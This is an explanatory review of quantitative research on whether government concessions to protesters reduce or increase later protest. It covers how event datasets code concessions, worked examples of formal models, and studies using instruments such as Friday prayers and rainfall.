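# Do government concessions increase or reduce later protest? The quantitative evidence, and what it implies for AI systems

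## What counts as a concession and how protest data record it

Governments respond to protest by using force, waiting for the protesters to go home, or granting some or all of their demands. Political scientists have written a great deal about force and much less about concessions, partly because many of them assumed that a protest ends once it has won something. Concessions may reduce later protest, since people who get what they wanted have less reason to return, but they also show people that protest can work, which may lead to more of it.

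In 2019, large crowds in Algeria protested against a plan by Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the country's long-time authoritarian leader, to seek a fifth term. Bouteflika dropped the plan, but the protests continued. Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, use this case to introduce the question of how concessions affect later protest. The case alone can't answer that question, because nobody can observe whether the crowds would have grown faster or given up if Bouteflika had held firm. Researchers therefore compare hundreds or thousands of protests. To do so they must first define a concession, and they have not all used the same definition.

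### Concession, repression and ignoring

A concession, which many studies call accommodation, is a non-repressive government response that grants or promises some or all of what protesters demand. A government represses protesters when it coerces them, by means ranging from arrests and bans to killing. It ignores them when it neither concedes nor represses.

A concession can be full or partial, but the distinction is hard to apply because protesters' demands can change. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong at first wanted only the withdrawal of a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. By the time the chief executive, Carrie Lam, withdrew the bill on 4 September, the movement had five demands, including an investigation of police violence and popular elections. Anyone entering her decision in a dataset has to choose whether to record it as a full concession, because it met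 the original demand, or a partial one, because it met one demand out of five.

Concessions also differ in whether the government acts or only makes a conciliatory statement. For example, a minister might free a jailed organiser, or only say on television that the protesters have a point. Statements are easy to make and to take back, so there is no strong reason to expect protesters to treat them like actions.

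The absence of repression is not a concession, because a government that merely ignores protesters grants them nothing. This holds whether being ignored angers or discourages them, which researchers dispute. Some research designs blur the distinction. Moore's *Repression of Dissent*, a study of Peru and Sri Lanka from 1955 to 1991, models a state that chooses between repression and accommodation, with no separate category for a government that does nothing. A similar problem arises when analysts place all government behaviour on a single scale from hostile to cooperative. A day without beatings scores as more cooperative than a day with them, so a government that merely stops beating people moves in the same direction as one that grants a demand.

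Other studies widen the category in the other direction by counting benefits that no protester requested. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) examined how Israeli government actions affected Palestinian attacks. Their data included actions as varied as raids, arrests and permission to build telephone lines in refugee camps. One of their examples of conciliation comes from Turkey, where the army opened schools and clinics to Kurds in the southeast in the mid-1990s. They acknowledge that such acts may not fully compensate for the original grievance. The acts may still reduce violence, but findings about them concern goodwill in general and do not necessarily apply when a government yields on the point at issue.

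### How news reports become data

Most of the numbers in this field come from event data, which record who did what to whom, and on what date (Reeves, Shellman and Stewart, *Fair & Balanced or Fit to Print?*). Researchers pick one or more news sources and draw up a list of categories. Then people, or a program with a dictionary of names and verbs, sort each reported act into a category.

The choice of source can change the results. Reeves and his co-authors built separate datasets for Indonesia and Cambodia from five news services, ran the same statistical models on each, and reached different conclusions depending on the service. In the Indonesian data, 58% of the events from the Associated Press were hostile, against 41% when they pooled the BBC, United Press International and Xinhua (the periods overlap but are not identical). Alimi and Maney's *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence* re-examines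 part of Dugan and Chenoweth's question using declassified Israeli security records. It argues that authorities try to conceal repression, so media-based data get the ratio of conciliation to repression wrong. If that is right, some protests recorded as having met only with a concession also met with repression.

Three datasets carry most of the cross-national work on concessions.

The first is NAVCO 3, the third version of the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes data, which Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis introduced in *Days of Rage*. Their research assistants read Agence France-Presse reports and coded over 112,000 observations by hand, covering 26 countries between 1991 and 2012 (five of them for only some of those years). Each observation is an event-day, meaning one act on one day. When a report mentioned how the state reacted, the coder rated the reaction on a seven-level scale,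 from full concession to all stated demands down to physical repression with intent to kill. Coders recorded a concession when the report explicitly tied it to the protest event. When the link was clear only from context, they still recorded it and noted their reasons.

Leuschner and Hellmeier, who use NAVCO 3 for their main analysis, count four of the seven levels as concessions:

- full accommodation, where the government surrenders to the demands
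- a material concession, an action that signals an intention to cooperate
- a non-material concession, a conciliatory statement with the same purpose
- a neutral response, such as asking a third party to help resolve the conflict

The neutral response is the one that may not be a concession. A government that calls in a mediator has granted nothing yet and may never do so. Leuschner and Hellmeier include this response because it differs from repression and leaves open whether the government is willing to compromise. That choice is defensible, but it makes their definition of a concession broader than the everyday one.

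The Mass Mobilization data have broader coverage but less detail. They span 162 countries from 1990 to 2014 and include any gathering of at least 50 people who make a demand of their own government (Clark and Regan, 2015, *Mass Mobilization Data Project Codebook and User's Manual*). Coders start with four newspapers (three American ones and the London *Times*) and widen the search if these yield fewer than 100 articles for a country in a year. Each row covers a whole protest, from its first day to its last, and records up to seven kinds of state response: accommodation, arrests, beatings, crowd dispersal, ignoring, killings and shootings.

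Accommodation in this scheme includes cases where the authorities granted the demand, as well as cases where they met the protest leaders or agreed to take up the demands in a formal meeting. The responses are also undated, so when a row lists both arrests and accommodation, researchers can't tell which came first or whether anyone was still protesting afterwards. This is a serious limitation for studying how a concession affects later protest, so researchers who care about sequence tend to prefer event-days.

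When using the "ignore" code, Clark and Regan's coders found it difficult or impossible to tell whether the state did nothing or the newspaper did not mention what it did. Clark and Regan suspect that in most such cases the state deliberately ignored the protest, since a reporter who describes the demand, the crowd and the violence would be unlikely to leave out the government's reaction. NAVCO 3 also has no state response on record for many protests, and Leuschner and Hellmeier cannot tell whether the state did not respond or the information is missing. So the comparison group in these studies, the protests that won nothing, includes repressed protests, ignored ones and an unknown number whose outcome no journalist reported.

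The oldest of the three is the Intranational Political Interactions project, which records daily acts by governments and their opponents in six Latin American and three African countries from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Researchers typically turn its categories into numbers. Shellman (2004), in *Measuring the Intensity of Intranational Political Events Data*, built scales from experts' judgements of how cooperative or hostile each type of act is, and found that the new scales changed the results of several statistical models. Carey (2006), in *The Dynamic Relationship between Protest and Repression*, used daily data from these nine countries in a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each side's behaviour today from what both sides did on previous days. In this approach, a concession is counted as cooperative behaviour by the state, and the analyst uses the order of events to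 infer that it influenced the opposition. Coders don't have to decide which protest a concession answered, but it may not have been a response to protest at all.

### How often governments concede

Concessions are rare in all of these data, though how rare depends on who is counting and over what.

| Data | Counted over | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mobilization (Leuschner and Hellmeier) | Whole protests | Accommodation, including meetings with leaders | Almost 10% |
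| NAVCO 3 (Leuschner and Hellmeier) | 2,587 anti-government protest events in 18 autocracies | Four response levels, including neutral | About 20% |
| NAVCO 3 (Leuschner and Hellmeier) | The same events | Full accommodation only | Under 2% |
| NAVCO 3 (Chenoweth and colleagues) | 43,704 event-days, violent and nonviolent | Direct concessions | 1.5% |

Leuschner and Hellmeier attribute NAVCO 3's rate, which is twice that of Mass Mobilization, to sampling. Mass Mobilization covers nearly every country. For NAVCO 3, Chenoweth and her co-authors chose countries of interest to researchers studying resistance, favoured the Middle East and Africa, and looked for places that had seen a massive uprising. Governments in such places are more often close to collapse, and most of the concessions in Leuschner and Hellmeier's sample indeed come from interim regimes, which hold power between one political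 order and the next.

Sampling probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the NAVCO and Mass Mobilization rates, because NAVCO's 20% includes neutral responses. Full accommodation accounts for less than two of those twenty percentage points, and neutral responses are the most common of the other three levels, so they must account for at least six. Without them, the NAVCO rate would be 14% or lower, which is much closer to the Mass Mobilization figure.

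The gap between 20% and 1.5% within NAVCO 3 itself is more striking. Leaving out violent acts, which rarely win concessions (61 in 17,404 event-days), raises the lower rate only to 2.3%. More of the gap presumably comes from the stricter definition of a concession, and from the larger count including verbal appeals as nonviolent acts, along with marches and sit-ins. The claim that protest rises by 40% in the week after a concession is based mostly on the weaker kinds of concession.

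Government responses also vary widely between protests. Klein and Regan (2018), in *Dynamics of Political Protests*, distinguish the cost of conceding, which rises as demands become more threatening to those in power, from the cost of disruption, which rises with a protest's size and length. Governments are more likely to accommodate protests when disruption is high and to use coercion when demands are threatening. Using 10,133 protests in the Mass Mobilization data, Graig Klein reports that the predicted rate of accommodation rises from 3% at the lowest level of disruption to 17% at the highest, and falls from 11% to 2.5% as the cost of conceding goes from its minimum to its maximum. Governments responded to 13.5% of the protests in more than one way.

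These differences create selection bias, which arises because protests that win concessions already differ from those that do not. Leuschner and Hellmeier report that protests with a concession in the Mass Mobilization data last almost seven days on average, compared with two days for the rest. Long protests are more disruptive, which brings concessions, and they give the government more time to offer them, so this difference does not prove that concessions prolong protest.

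### What counts as later protest

Studies differ as much in how they measure the outcome as in how they define a concession. Leuschner and Hellmeier count protest events over the following seven days. Most of their models count only events within the same small grid square, so the count falls to zero if a movement shifts to another city. Their country-level analysis would still include those protests. Counting participants instead of events can give the opposite result. If a single march of 50,000 gives way to four rallies of 5,000, the number of events quadruples while the number of people falls by more than half. Dugan and Chenoweth count violent attacks per month. Other researchers ask whether the same group challenges the government again within a year, or whether the regime survives.

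Studies that measure the same outcome can reach different results if they use different time windows. Carey found that reactions to hostile acts were most intense in the first one to four days, and a burst that short may not show up in an annual total. Leuschner and Hellmeier acknowledge that concessions might increase protest in the short term but still deter a full-blown revolution, an effect their weekly data could not detect.

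A concession can also raise one risk to a ruler while lowering another. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite research by Woo and Conrad (2019) on authoritarian rulers who create new democratic institutions. These institutions raise the risk that the population mobilises against the ruler but lower the risk of a coup by members of the elite. Someone who studied only protest would conclude that the concession backfired, even though it may have benefited a ruler who feared a coup more than mass protest.

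## Why a concession could end protest or prolong it

The same account of why people protest can support either the view that concessions calm protest or the view that they encourage it. In this account, a person protests if p × b exceeds c, where p is the chance of winning, b is the value of what remains to be won, and c is the expected loss from missed wages, arrest and injury.

A concession lowers b because the government has handed over part of what people wanted (the satisfaction effect). It may also raise p, since people who have just seen the government give way may think it likely to do so again (the learning effect). Whether protest falls or grows depends on which effect is larger, and predicting that requires knowing how much the government gave and what people believed about the government beforehand.

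### One person's choice, in numbers

Suppose people don't know whether their government is weak or strong, and put the chance that it is weak at 0.3. Weak governments concede with probability 0.6 and strong ones with probability 0.1. Protest wins with probability 0.4 against a weak government and 0.05 against a strong one. Before the government responds, the chance of winning is

p = (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.155

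Someone who values complete victory at 100 and puts the burden of protesting at 20 stays home, because the expected gain is only 15.5.

Now the government concedes something. Out of 100 such governments, 30 would be weak, and 18 of those would concede. Of the 70 strong ones, 7 would concede. That makes 18 weak governments among the 25 that concede, so the belief in weakness rises from 0.3 to 0.72, and the chance of winning nearly doubles:

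p = (0.72 × 0.4) + (0.28 × 0.05) = 0.302

The person now protests if 0.302 × b exceeds 20, that is, when more than about 66 of the original 100 remains to be won. Someone who had stayed home would now join if the government granted a quarter of the demands, but would still stay home if it granted half.

The figure of 66 applies to a person with a cost of 20, but the threshold for total turnout is lower. Before the concession, everyone whose cost is below 15.5 protests (assuming they all value victory at 100). Afterwards, everyone whose cost is below 0.302 × b does, so the crowd grows if more than about 51 remains. If the government grants half the demands, the crowd stays nearly the same size, because 0.302 × 50 is 15.1. The concession has two large effects that nearly cancel, so an observer might conclude that it did nothing.

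People also learn from a refusal. Of the 75 governments that do not concede, only 12 are weak, so people's belief that the government is weak drops to 0.16, and p drops to 0.106. Protests that won nothing are therefore not a neutral baseline. If people update their beliefs this way, part of the gap in later protest between those who won a concession and those who didn't comes from discouragement among those who got nothing.

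People learn more from a concession when it is more surprising. If strong governments conceded half as often as weak ones, with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the belief that the government is weak would rise only to 0.46, and the person in the example would join only if about 95 of the 100 remained. If everybody already knew that the government was weak, p would be 0.4 from the start, so the person would already be protesting and a concession could only reduce the reason to continue. The learning effect should therefore be strongest under governments with a reputation for never backing down.

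The rule fits a group that decides together better than it fits an individual. One more marcher hardly changes the chance of winning, so a person who counted only the difference they made would almost never protest. The rule also holds c fixed, although a concession may change it by persuading people that the police won't shoot. And it leaves out governments that concede and repress at once, a mixture that Mark Lichbach argued increases dissent.

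### Pierskalla's game

In *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation*, Pierskalla (2009) treats the opposition as a single organisation, such as a party or a union, with a core of activists and a wider network of supporters, so the model does not have to explain why any one person would march. In the game, the opposition first chooses whether to protest. If it protests, the government either accommodates or represses. The opposition then either stands down or escalates into open conflict, and the game ends.

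Pierskalla writes the payoffs as letters, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Some letters differ from Pierskalla's so that p still means the chance of winning.

- G is the value of office to the government (200), and O is the value to the opposition of overthrowing it (100).
- v is the value of the compromise, which the opposition gains and the government loses (30).
- The opposition pays m to organise a protest (5) and e to escalate (10), and loses r if the government represses it (5).
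- The government pays k to repress (8) and w if open conflict breaks out (20).
- π is the chance that the government wins an open conflict after repression (0.8).

| What happens | Government's payoff | Opposition's payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protest | G | 0 | 200 and 0 |
| Accommodation, then the opposition stands down | G − v | v − m | 170 and 25 |
| Accommodation, then escalation | G − v − w | −m − e | 150 and −15 |
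| Repression, then the opposition stands down | G − k | −m − r | 192 and −10 |
| Repression, then escalation | πG − k − w | (1 − π)O − m − r − e | 132 and 0 |

Solving the game starts with the last move. After repression, the opposition gets −10 by standing down and 0 by escalating, so it escalates. After accommodation, it gets 25 by standing down and −15 by escalating, so it stands down. The government can foresee these responses, so it expects 132 from repression and 170 from accommodation, and it accommodates. The opposition can foresee that choice and protests, because it expects protest to win a compromise worth 25 and silence to get it 0.

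If the government is stronger, with a 0.95 chance of winning an open conflict, escalating after repression would give the opposition −15, so it would stand down and take −10. The government would therefore repress any protest, and the opposition, knowing this, would not protest. Pierskalla finds that these are the only two outcomes under realistic assumptions: strong governments deter protest, and weak ones end it with a compromise.

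Protest never continues after a concession in this game because Pierskalla assumes the opposition would have no chance of winning if it escalated at that point. Pierskalla reasons that the compromise is credible and hard to reverse, so the wider public already has what it wanted and won't turn out for a fight. A footnote allows some chance of winning, but only if it is low enough that the opposition still prefers to stand down, which assumes the result in question.

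The opposition also forfeits the compromise if it escalates, although the government still loses what it conceded. This assumption matters as much as the zero chance of victory after a concession. Suppose the opposition's chance of victory after a concession is instead 0.2, the same as after repression. If it forfeits the compromise by escalating, escalation is worth 5 and standing down is worth 25, so it still stands down. If it keeps the compromise even when it loses the fight, escalation is worth 29, so it fights on. Pierskalla requires the compromise to be hard to reverse, so the opposition would presumably keep it.

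In a second version of the game, the opposition does not know whether the government is strong or weak. Strong governments repress and weak ones accommodate, so a concession reveals that the government is weak. A weak government always falls if the opposition escalates after repression, but Pierskalla assumes that it cannot fall after a concession. The opposition therefore stands down even though it knows the government is weak.

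Leuschner and Hellmeier object that autocracies often lack the stable demands and credible promises this argument needs. But their data can't do much to refute Pierskalla's game, which is about compromises that the government actually carries out. Fewer than 2% of the protest events Leuschner and Hellmeier studied in NAVCO 3 won full accommodation. More protest after a conciliatory statement or an offer of mediation would be consistent with Pierskalla's assumptions.

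A more serious limit is that the game is played only once. Pierskalla points out that governments have a reason to build a reputation for refusing concessions, because that reputation deters protest in the long run. If so, a concession could end the current protest and still encourage the next one.

Pierskalla also adds a third player, such as army officers who would like to seize power if the government is weak. A weak government then can't concede when a strong one would repress, because conceding would reveal its weakness and the officers would overthrow it. In one possible outcome, both weak and strong governments concede, the protesters go home, and the officers attempt a coup anyway. Pierskalla compares this to Thailand in 2006, when the military removed the Shinawatra government after long protests. Woo and Conrad found the opposite trade-off for new democratic institutions.

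### Concessions as evidence of weakness

The idea that concessions are dangerous because they expose weakness is much older than game theory. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression?*, trace it to Machiavelli, who advised rulers to concede either nothing or as much as they could. They also cite de Tocqueville, who thought Louis XVI made a mistake by calling the Estates-General, France's national assembly, in 1789.

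*So You Say You Want a Revolution* (Ginkel and Smith 1999) models this kind of reasoning with three actors: a repressive government, career dissidents, and ordinary people deciding whether to join them. A concession can reveal that the regime is weak, which hurts it in later bargaining. Ginkel and Smith conclude that governments rarely concede, and the event data support this. They also find that dissidents are better at setting off mass protest where repression is harsh. One plausible reason is that protest there is so dangerous that people take it as strong evidence that the regime can be beaten.

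Ginkel and Smith disagree with Pierskalla less than this suggests, because they also argue, as Leuschner and Hellmeier note, that concessions make a revolution less likely. A concession can weaken the government's position in the next round of bargaining, which raises p in the simple rule, and still reduce people's wish to overthrow it, which lowers b. Ginkel and Smith expect the fall in b to matter more for revolution.

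Acemoglu and Robinson show how large a concession has to be to calm people who might read it as weakness. In their model, a rich elite faces unrest among the poor and can repress, grant full democracy, or make a limited concession, such as giving the vote only to the middle class. The elite may be tough, flexible or weak, and a revolt succeeds only if it is weak. When the poor know which kind they face, a tough elite represses, a flexible one makes the limited concession, a weak one grants full democracy, and nobody revolts.

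When the poor do not know, they revolt after a limited concession if their belief that the elite is weak exceeds this threshold:

(value of the concession + cost of a failed revolt) ÷ (gain from a successful revolt + cost of a failed revolt)

Suppose the poor would gain 100 from a successful revolt and lose 20 from a failed one. They would revolt after a concession worth 40 if they believed the probability that the elite is weak was above 0.5, and after one worth 70 if they believed it was above 0.75. If they believed it was 0.72, as in the worked example, they would revolt after the smaller concession and accept the larger one.

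The uncertainty can lead to two patterns of behaviour. In one, a weak elite sometimes makes a limited concession, hoping to pass for a flexible one, and the poor sometimes revolt. In the other, the poor treat every limited concession as a sign of weakness, so a flexible elite stops offering them and chooses repression or full democracy, whichever harms it less. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Argentina's landed elite responded to unrest in 1912 with full-scale democratisation, when it could have extended political rights only to the urban middle classes.

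A weakness of the second pattern is that nobody makes limited concessions in it, so the poor can never find out whether they interpret such concessions correctly. The model allows for their belief but is not evidence that real protesters hold it.

Protesters can also learn from one another. *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) models two citizens who decide in turn whether to revolt, each with some private information about how bad the regime is. The revolt succeeds only if both take part. The ruler has no such private information, so the citizens learn nothing about the regime from the concession itself.

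A concession to the first citizen makes that person less willing to revolt. But if the first citizen revolts anyway, the second infers that the first must have had very bad news about the regime, and becomes more willing to join. The concession therefore prevents some revolts but makes the rest more likely to spread. A concession to the second citizen, however, makes both less willing to revolt. If this is right, researchers who study only protests already under way will observe the increased spread but not the revolts that concessions prevented.

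### Who remains when the moderates accept

Most movements contain moderates who would settle for part of what they want and radicals who would not. A concession may satisfy the moderates and leave the radicals in charge.

Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, models how concessions affect violence by a terrorist group made up of extremists and moderates. While both factions are active, the amount of violence is an average of what each prefers, weighted by influence. For instance, if extremists want ten attacks a month, moderates want four, and they have equal influence, the group carries out seven. The government then makes the smallest offer that the moderates will accept. Once the moderates lay down their weapons, the extremists carry out the ten attacks a month that they prefer.

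A government might make the offer anyway, because the former terrorists help it find those still fighting. Their help also gives the government a reason to keep its word, which eases the commitment problem. The model therefore predicts that concessions make a conflict more violent but shorter.

Bueno de Mesquita's leading example is ETA, the Basque separatist group. It killed 73 people from 1968 to 1977 and 235 from 1978 to 1980, around the time Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy. Palestinian attacks killed more people in the four years after the 1993 Oslo agreement than in the 15 years before it. Bueno de Mesquita picked these cases to illustrate a puzzle, so they do not show how often more violence follows concessions.

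Another explanation is that extremists attack to wreck negotiations. If that were the main cause, deaths should cluster around talks and elections. Bueno de Mesquita found slightly more deaths per month at such times in the seven years after Oslo, but the difference was far from statistically significant. This is consistent with the argument about who remains active after a concession, but doesn't confirm it.

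In the model, a concession can also reduce violence. When the moderates leave, they may take money and supporters with them, and donors may stop giving. If the extremists lose enough support and money, violence falls even though they want more of it. Protest is much more vulnerable to these losses than terrorism because it depends mainly on the number of people who take part, while a dozen extremists can carry out a bombing.

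*Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, by De Vogel and Sun, models how a promise of reform can end a protest even when the ruler is free to break it afterward. In the model, moderates value the promise of reform for its own sake, while radicals care only about reforms that the ruler carries out. After a promise, some moderates go home. The protest is then too small to stop the ruler from breaking the promise, so radicals give up as well. Promises work less well as moderates lose trust in the ruler.

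De Vogel and Sun illustrate their theory with Morocco's February 20 Movement, which began in 2011. Sammy Badran conducted 46 interviews there with activists, party leaders and members of parliament. He told Jadaliyya that the regime had coordinated concessions with repression and that the movement had demobilised relatively peacefully. His account fits the theory, but because the regime used both, it is hard to know how much of the decline was due to the concessions.

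Bueno de Mesquita could be right, and so could de Vogel and Sun. If most people leave a movement after a concession and the few who stay turn to violence, the number of participants falls while the number of attacks rises.

### Demands that grow in the street

Leuschner and Hellmeier argue that concessions may also fail to end protest because people want more by the time the government gives in. Under a repressive government, many people hide their opinions and there are few independent organisations to collect their complaints, so they discover how widespread the discontent is only when a large protest breaks out. Protesters then exchange ideas in the street and form new demands, which can grow from a change in one policy to a change of regime.

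Such movements often have no leaders who could accept an offer on everyone's behalf. The Hong Kong protesters of 2019 organised without leaders after the authorities cracked down on activists from the Umbrella Movement of 2014, so the government struggled to find representatives to negotiate with.

In the simple rule, b grows while the protest goes on. Suppose the withdrawal of the extradition bill was worth 40 to a protester, and the four later demands were worth 80 together. The total at stake rose from 40 to 120. Withdrawing the bill then left 80 to be won, twice as much as when the protests began. The protester could have good reason to continue without having learned anything from the concession.

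This better explains why protest might continue after a concession than why a concession would increase it. Demands can multiply whether or not the government gives way, and in Hong Kong they did so before Carrie Lam withdrew the bill. If she had refused to withdraw it, the protester in this example would have had all 120 left to fight for. The concession itself brings out more people only through the learning effect, by raising their hopes of winning or leading them to ask for things they had thought out of reach.

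Diverse demands also help the government by making a movement easier to split. Leuschner and Hellmeier accept that a concession can divide the groups within a movement and make it less attractive to the wider public. They think this rarely happens in autocracies, but their argument about changing demands does not rule it out.

The argument implies that a concession should work better in the first days of a protest, when most people want the same thing, than later. Hong Kong's government did not even postpone the extradition bill until it had faced weeks of mass protest.

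## Protest in the week after a concession

In theory, a concession could end protest or prolong it. In the Mass Mobilization data, protests with a concession last almost seven days on average, compared with two days for other protests. Leuschner and Hellmeier found that this gap remains after controlling for protest size and violence, but selection bias could still explain all of it.

Suppose concessions have no effect on whether a protest continues. There are 100 persistent protests and 100 brief ones, and 70% of the persistent protests and 20% of the brief ones will continue into the next week. The government concedes to 30% of the persistent protests and 5% of the brief ones.

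| | Persistent protests | Brief protests | All protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government concedes | 21 of 30 continue | 1 of 5 continues | 22 of 35 continue (63%) |
| Government does not concede | 49 of 70 continue | 19 of 95 continue | 68 of 165 continue (41%) |

Protest continues in 63% of the cases with a concession and 41% of the others, so a concession that has no effect seems to make protest about 1.5 times as likely to continue. Comparing persistent protests only with other persistent ones, and brief protests only with other brief ones, would show that the concession made no difference. But newspapers don't report how persistent a protest will be, so researchers have to guess from things like the size of the crowd.

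The bias can also run the other way. If the government conceded to 5% of the persistent protests and 30% of the brief ones, perhaps because the brief ones made demands that were easier to meet, protest would continue in 27% of the cases with a concession and 49% of the others. Concessions would then seem to reduce protest even though they had no effect. The direction in which a comparison is likely to mislead depends on which protests governments concede to.

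### Which protests win concessions

Klein and Regan studied 10,133 protests in 161 countries. They scored disruption from 1 to 9, based on each protest's size, length and location. A one-day protest by 75 people in a major city scores low, and a three-day protest by 12,000 people in the capital scores high. They also scored the cost of conceding from 1 to 5, based on the demand, whether the protesters used violence, and whether they had made the demand before.

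The two scores also matter in combination. When both are low, governments disregard the protest 75% of the time. When both are high, as when a huge crowd wants the president to resign, governments coerce the protesters 34% of the time and accommodate them only 6% of the time.

How disruptive protesters are and how much they demand bias a study of later protest in opposite directions. Disruptive protests win more concessions and are presumably harder to stop, which makes concessions appear to prolong protest. People who want to bring down a government win fewer concessions than people who want a pay rise and probably keep protesting for longer, which makes concessions appear to reduce protest.

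There are signs of the calming bias in Leuschner and Hellmeier's data. Protests for a change of policy win concessions more often than protests for a change of regime, and a week in which people demanded a policy change is followed by about 70% fewer protests than a similar week in which they didn't. When Leuschner and Hellmeier compare only weeks from the same place and year, the difference shrinks to 30% and they can't distinguish it from zero. So we can't assume that selection always exaggerates the protest that follows a concession.

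Concessions may also raise a protest's disruption score, which could explain part of the link between disruption and accommodation. The score depends partly on how long a protest lasts, including any days after the government gave way, so a concession that prolongs a protest also raises its score. Klein and Regan's explanation, that governments yield to disruption, is still plausible.

Lewis, who studied how long protests in Africa last, argues that a protest gains momentum from its size, its location and the people who take part. Klein and Regan's disruption score also includes size and location. If both analyses are right, the features that win a concession are much the same as those that keep a protest going, as in the first example.

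Survey experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the researcher chooses the features of the imaginary protest. Leuschner, in *The Causes and Consequences of Government Concessions to Protests*, ran such experiments with politicians in Belgium and Sweden. The politicians were most willing to concede to peaceful protests, but they tolerated more disruption if they expected their own voters to be in the crowd. They were also more willing to concede when they already agreed with the protesters. Large protests made them more likely to discuss the matter within their party and to police the protest.

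The preferences that Belgian politicians expressed in survey experiments may not hold for an autocrat facing a crowd. But the experiments do show that politicians' choices depend on things that no event dataset records, such as their own opinion of the demand. A government that already agreed with the protesters may offer more, and do so more sincerely, than one that concedes under pressure.

### Crowds that already expect to win

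People are more willing to march when they think the government is about to give in, so a large crowd may be a result of an expected concession as well as a cause of it. Butcher and Pinckney (2022) tried to separate these two effects in *Friday on my mind*.

To do this, they needed an instrumental variable, something that makes crowds larger but has no other connection with whether the government concedes. They chose Fridays in predominantly Muslim countries. On Fridays people gather at the mosque for communal prayer, where they can tell each other that they intend to march and see who else is going. Protests are therefore larger on Fridays for reasons that have little to do with what people expect from the government that week.

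In the 14 predominantly Muslim countries in NAVCO 3, nonviolent protests drew 16,022 people on average on Fridays and 7,824 on other days. In the other 12 countries, Friday protests were smaller than protests on other days.

Butcher and Pinckney found that larger protests won more concessions when they compared protests by size, but fewer when they used only the extra turnout that came from Fridays. In the Friday analysis, an increase from about 100 people to about 12,000 lowered the chance of a concession by 9.5 percentage points. They repeated this analysis with separate data on 34 predominantly Muslim countries, counting any concession to the opposition on the day of a protest or in the next three days. In these data, an increase from about 1,270 people to about 27,180 lowered the chance by 17 points.

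The sizes of these effects can't be taken literally. Governments conceded on about 3% of the protest days in the NAVCO analysis and 14.1% in the other, so drops of 9.5 and 17 percentage points from those averages would put the probability of a concession below zero. This happens because Butcher and Pinckney fitted a straight line to a relationship that must flatten out before the probability reaches zero.

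The direction of the effect is more believable, though the evidence for it also has weak points. Butcher and Pinckney's NAVCO result is no longer statistically significant when they drop the country-years in which Friday is part of the weekend. This removes more than half of the observations, and the estimate for one of their two measures of size barely changes. The result from the other data loses significance when they count concessions over a week instead of three days. Fridays also differ in more than turnout, with an average of 1.82 deaths on Friday protest days compared with 0.2 on other protest days. Butcher and Pinckney control for deaths and for the involvement of Islamic groups, but a government that is shooting at people may be unwilling to concede for reasons the death count doesn't capture.

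Their explanation is that governments concede when they learn something new from a protest. In Bahrain in 2011, the crowds were enormous for the size of the country, but the Sunni-led government did not concede. The protesters came mostly from the Shia majority, whose opposition the government already knew about. The protests in Tunis before President Ben Ali fell were fairly small, tens of thousands at most, but they brought together unions, women's organisations, youth groups and religious parties. A government can expect a large crowd on a Friday, so it learns little from one.

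Johansen (2025), in *Unsurprising Protests*, found something similar in 15,650 country-months from autocracies. Larger protests won more concessions, but the effect was weaker where rulers already learn the opposition's size and demands from democratic-looking institutions. Johansen compared months within the same country and did not isolate turnout that was independent of people's expectations, which may be why the average effect of protest size was positive rather than negative.

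Butcher and Pinckney's result matters for later protest mainly because the relationship between crowds and concessions changes sign. If that is right, much of the ordinary link between the two comes from shared expectations. People who sense that a government is about to yield turn out this week and will probably turn out next week as well. If the government then concedes as expected, the data will show a concession followed by a lot of protest, even though the concession itself may not have changed anyone's decision to protest.

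### Protests that never take place

Expectations also affect which protests happen. A government that expects a protest can ban gatherings or arrest the organisers, and people who expect to be beaten may stay at home. Ritter and Conrad therefore argue in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that the protests researchers observe are an unrepresentative sample. Where a government represses in advance, only very determined groups still protest. The government then has no obvious best response, since repression has already failed to stop them.

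Ritter and Conrad used rain as their instrument, on the theory that it keeps half-hearted protesters at home but doesn't affect whether the police obey orders. In November 2012, for example, tropical downpours reduced turnout at a Bangkok rally where organisers had expected tens of thousands of people. Ritter and Conrad combined daily rainfall with records of dissent and repression in 1,159 provinces of 54 African countries between 1990 and 2012, more than six million province-days. They also examined 48 American states between 1974 and 1995.

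In a simple comparison across the African provinces, each extra act of dissent is associated with 0.233 more acts of repression. When Ritter and Conrad used only the dissent that rainfall could predict, the figure was 0.271 in the democracies but 0.010 in the non-democracies. The standard error for the non-democracies is 0.058, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.10 to 0.12. That range excludes the original 0.233, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the lower estimate. In the United States, the relationship remained, at 0.397.

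They had no direct measure of preventive repression, so they assumed that non-democracies do more of it. In the first step of the analysis, rainfall is also associated with slightly more dissent in the African democracies and the United States, which fits their theory badly. Each equation includes two measures of rainfall, so either one is hard to interpret alone, but the estimates for democracies still deserve less confidence than their small standard errors suggest.

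Ritter and Conrad's argument is about repression, but it applies to any government response. In an autocracy, protesters are mostly people the government failed to deter. They may well keep protesting whether the government concedes or refuses. This doesn't by itself distort a comparison between protests that won something and protests that didn't, since both consist of determined people. But the findings apply to these people, and may not apply to the larger number who would have protested if it had been safer.

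A government can also concede before anyone protests. If it cancels a fuel price rise because it fears a riot, and no riot takes place, coders have no protest event to attach the concession to. The concessions that best prevent protest are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

### An estimate from 18 autocracies

Leuschner and Hellmeier tried to reduce these problems by comparing weeks of protest in the same place. They used 2,587 events from NAVCO 3 in which activists in an autocracy demonstrated, rallied or held a sit-in against their own government. The events took place in 169 grid cells (squares on a map) across 18 countries between 1991 and 2012.

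They then joined the events into episodes, putting two protests in the same episode if both took place in the same cell no more than seven days apart. They chose seven days because many protests recur weekly, such as those after Friday prayers in the Arab world. This gave 1,194 episodes. They considered using organisers and demands as well, but reporters often don't know who organised a protest, and demands can change while the organisers stay the same. Because they used only date and place, two unrelated protests in one city can end up in the same episode.

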